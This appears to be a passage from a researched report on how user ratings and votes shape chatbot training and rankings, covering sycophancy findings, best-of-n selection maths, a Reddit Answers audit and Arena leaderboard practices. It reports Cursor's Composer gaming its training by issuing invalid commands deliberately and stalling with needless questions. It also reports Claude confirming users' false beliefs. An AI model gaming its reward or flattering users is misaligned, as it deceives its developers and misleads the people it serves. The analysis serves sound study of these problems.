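The ratings also varied with what the user had noticed. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement, often including an expression of regret. The low share is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs. The difference still suggests that ratings can reflect harms users recognise but will not reflect those they don't. Most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held it at the end of the conversation.

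These results don't establish that the harmful replies caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and the researchers could not tell how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who confide in a chatbot over dozens of messages may rate more generously. The pattern held within each subject area, so higher ratings for personal topics than for technical ones don't fully explain it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which assigned affirming replies at random, also support a causal link. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot, in which case their ratings would reflect what they want.

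The researchers then tested whether a reward model would pass this tendency on. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these up to 32 times, and a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best answer. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The reward model therefore did not strongly favour disempowering answers, as the raw thumbs might suggest it would, but it did not screen them out either. The AI model that judged whether answers were disempowering was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

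### How developers use reactions now

Developers still use feedback from users. Sharma and colleagues, who collected most of their data after the GPT-4o episode, describe human feedback as still central to training, alongside artificial examples based on written principles. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, which had significantly increased daily use, and could now benefit from it.

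The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, adds that engagement metrics were reportedly taking precedence in the last stage of OpenAI's training. It connects this with ChatGPT's habit of ending replies with several suggestions for what to ask next. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions instead learned to ask fewer questions and say goodbye. A chatbot learns one habit or the other depending on whether the developer rewards pleasant endings or return visits, and neither reward measures whether the person got what they needed. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

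The most detailed public description from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the description to March, Cursor's coding model, Composer, suggests changes to a program, and the company records whether the user keeps each change or sends a dissatisfied message. Cursor trains the model on these reactions, checks whether the new version has lost any abilities, and can release it within about five hours. After this training, according to daily.dev, users kept Composer's changes 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

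Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. Cursor threw away examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately instead of risking a bad result. It also learned to put off making changes by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed both problems and adjusted the training. The company argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to finish a task, because their complaints expose it.

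That argument is stronger for code than for conversation. A programmer whose software stops working has a reason to reject the change, but the people who acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed mostly saw nothing to complain about. Even a programmer may keep a change with a security flaw and discover the flaw months later, long after Cursor has counted the change as a success.

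## Choosing outputs and models by votes

Developers can also use votes to choose between texts or models without training a generator on the votes. A reward model trained on votes can pick the best of several drafts to show the user. Developers can compare existing comments or whole models in the same way. Meta, for example, used predicted hearts to compare versions of its chatbot. In each case, picking the highest score favours texts or models that the score overrates.

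### The best of n drafts

Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts for one prompt is called best-of-n sampling. If the scores and readers' true preferences are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then

**expected gain = ρ × σ × m(n)**

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true preference among drafts for the same prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true preference among those drafts (not the function in the Bradley–Terry formula). The last term, m(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of n scores is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score corresponds to a difference of ρσ in true preference.

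| Drafts | m(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31σ | 0.62σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75σ | 1.50σ |

A reward model with a correlation of 0.3 picks the better of two random drafts about 60% of the time. The draft it scores highest out of four would beat a fresh draft in about 59% of comparisons, and the one it scores highest out of 100 would do so in about 71%. Writing 100 drafts instead of four gives 2.4 times the gain but takes 25 times as much computation. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain with no extra computation per answer.

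More labels improve the reward model, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted the best gain with a curve that rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this curve, each tenfold increase in labels adds slightly less than the last.

The developer has to measure ρ on drafts like those the reward model will judge, because the LitBench model agreed with 78% of forum votes but did much worse on AI-written stories. If the drafts are nearly identical, σ is small and choosing the best one gains little, even with a perfect reward model.

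### When the highest scores mislead

The formula assumes that scores are as informative at the top of the range as in the middle. Suppose one draft in 50 is excessively cheerful. The reward model scores it above every ordinary draft, but readers like it one standard deviation less than an ordinary draft. Among ordinary drafts, the correlation is still 0.3.

| Drafts | Chance of at least one gushing draft | Gain from the formula | Actual gain |
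|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.31σ | 0.21σ |
| 6 | 11% | 0.38σ | 0.22σ |
| 16 | 28% | 0.53σ | 0.11σ |
| 100 | 87% | 0.75σ | −0.77σ |

With 100 drafts, at least one is nearly always gushing, and the reward model picks it. A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because only 4% of pairs would contain a gushing draft. Length, bullet points or emojis could have the same effect. *From Lists to Emojis* found that even biased examples making up less than 1% of the data could introduce a significant format bias.

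*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a version of this for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. More drafts then help at first and later do harm. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

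n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where the μs are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and the σs their standard deviations. If correct answers lead by one point on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A developer who knows only the reward model's average accuracy therefore can't tell how many drafts are safe.

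Wrong labels can make performance start to decline with fewer drafts. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were noisy, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Performance fell once the reward model had more than 16 drafts to choose from.

The safest remedy is to have people compare the chosen drafts with random ones at several values of n and measure the gain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so a few measurements can locate a peak. Raters aren't needed when answers can be checked. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all marked right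 or wrong, so a developer can see which answers a reward model picks from a large pool.

### Which comments Reddit Answers selects

Reddit Answers is a search feature that answers questions using posts and comments from across Reddit, quoting some of them. Quoting a thread's top comment resembles best-of-n, with the forum's score in place of a reward model. In the mental health threads that Ye and colleagues studied, upvotes correlated only weakly (0.08) with GPT-4's ratings. By the formula, the most upvoted of 100 replies would be just 0.2 standard deviations better than average.

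Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan audited the feature in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026). They condensed 10,000 posts from 20 advice and support forums into short questions and submitted each one three times. They then downloaded the threads behind the answers, 14.68 million comments in all, and compared the comments the system listed or quoted with others in the same thread.

The typical selected comment outscored 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected comment outscored 45%. The selected comment appeared 1.2 hours after the post, and the unselected one 5.9 hours after. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. Only 0.53% of selected comments had a score of zero or less, a tenth of the rate among all comments. When the researchers considered these features together, score mattered most. A one-standard-deviation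 increase in a comment's score rank multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, enough to raise a 5% chance to 13%.

The system also favoured some ways of writing. The next table shows how the odds of selection change when a feature increases by one standard deviation, first overall and then among comments with equal score, position and age. The last column shows whether the forums' own votes favoured the feature.

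| Feature | Overall | At equal visibility | Community votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | +49% | +21% | Favoured |
| Personal experience | −21% | −14% | Disfavoured |
| Positive emotion | −20% | −8% | Disfavoured |
| Toxicity | No clear change | −5% | Slightly favoured |

The system and the voters therefore mostly agree, but the system independently favors formal text over personal stories. It also partly offsets the voters' slight liking for toxic comments. The result for positive emotion is weak because it shrank from 20% to 4% when the researchers looked only at direct replies to the post.

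In *VASTU*, by contrast, comments in which people wrote about themselves scored higher on advice forums. The two studies measured this differently, and the audit compared comments only within a thread and drew on 8,590 communities, so it remains uncertain how voters regard personal stories.

Goyal and colleagues could not see how the system ranks comments. A comment that answers the question directly may get more votes and also be selected more often, even if the system doesn't use the score. A check on posts partly addresses this, because each question came from a real post that was relevant by design. The system found that post 36% of the time for large forums and 43% for small ones. A post with ten times the score had about 64% higher odds of being found in the large forums and about 42% higher odds in the small ones. Visibility therefore seems to help even among relevant posts, although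 well-written posts may be both more popular and easier to find.

Which posts are selected largely determines what the reader sees. When two runs of a question from a large forum retrieved the same posts, the answers were nearly identical 90% of the time. The final rewriting hides much of the personal experience that remains. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers, so a reader may mistake one person's story for general advice.

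### Ranking models with blind votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the results to a scale on which a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties.

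This design avoids several problems with forum scores. The voter sees both replies, so neither has a head start, and there are no earlier votes to follow. Showing each model equally often on the left and right cancels any preference for one side. Reply speed can still affect votes, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts for how long replies take to load.

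Arena's voters are volunteers who choose their own prompts, and other people may prefer different models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since models with nearly equal scores easily swap places. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both regions studied, which matters to developers whose users are mostly retired.

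The prompts also change over time, so a model can move up or down the ranking even if the model itself stays the same. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%.

### Adjusting for length and cheerfulness

Arena's staff noticed in 2024 that some small models ranked surprisingly high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, it becomes

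P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)), with z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The βs are the models' strengths, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two equally strong models write 400 and 200 words. Then z is 1/3, and the longer reply wins 54% of the time. The adjusted ranking attributes that advantage to length instead of the model. Arena's version also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

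After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Like balancing preference pairs by length, the adjustment may remove some real preference, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Only an experiment that varies length but not substance could separate their effects.

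Arena later applied the same method to tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each reply, in what it called *sentiment control*. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't adjust for model quality, so cheerful models may have won partly because they were better. Adjusting for tone, emojis and formatting together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

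The right adjustment can also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it investigated.

### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

A company that tests several versions of a model on Arena and publishes only the best one is using best-of-n, with voters as the judges. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

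Meta's published score was for the experimental version that dropped when Arena adjusted for tone, which differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show a difference in performance. That is correct, since the margins were about 21 points each way and a gap of 17 is within ordinary chance. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that chance.

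A margin of error of 21 points implies a standard error of about 11. By the best-of-n calculation, keeping the higher-scoring of two identical versions would therefore add about 6 points on average. Keeping the best of 27 would add about 22, enough to win 53% of comparisons against an equal model. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that it disappears as new votes arrive. The effect of luck does shrink as votes accumulate, so the two estimates are compatible.

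Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. By the formula, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. A real test of two different versions of a larger model gave scores of 1,059 and 1,097, so differences of that size are possible, though chance may account for part of the gap in this test.

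LMArena considers it legitimate to choose the best version if the versions really differ, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a good defence if Arena's voters are the target audience. New votes would correct a lucky score, but not the advantage of a version that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other people.

Access to Arena's prompts can also help a company tailor its models to the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. The researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from the site.

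| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement did not extend to general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not people, had judged the 500 prompts, so the experiment can't show how much a model would rise in the public ranking. But it suggests that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar ones. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

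Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. The two sides also disagreed about whether the private tests followed a published policy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already described anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

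### What Arena does now

Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena still shares the results only with that company. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of versions, for example to three at a time. Arena instead lists only models that are, or soon will be, publicly available, and it removes a model tested before release if the released version differs.

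Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This works less well if the old votes stay in the average. In that case, a version that gained 11 points by luck from 3,000 votes would still have nearly 7 of those points after 2,000 new votes.

Arena has also changed how it handles votes. It limits repeated prompts, discards conversations in which users try to find out a model's name, and removes voters with statistically unusual patterns. It gives less weight to frequently shown pairs of models and publishes a list of models it has retired.

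In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Users in these chats tended to vote for the reply on the left and for models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added terms for both biases to its formula, as it had for style.

Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, based on signals such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. One of these signals, "steerability", at first measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Agents could score only after making a mistake, so those that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September, Arena began judging every reply, so that agents also get credit for needing no correction.
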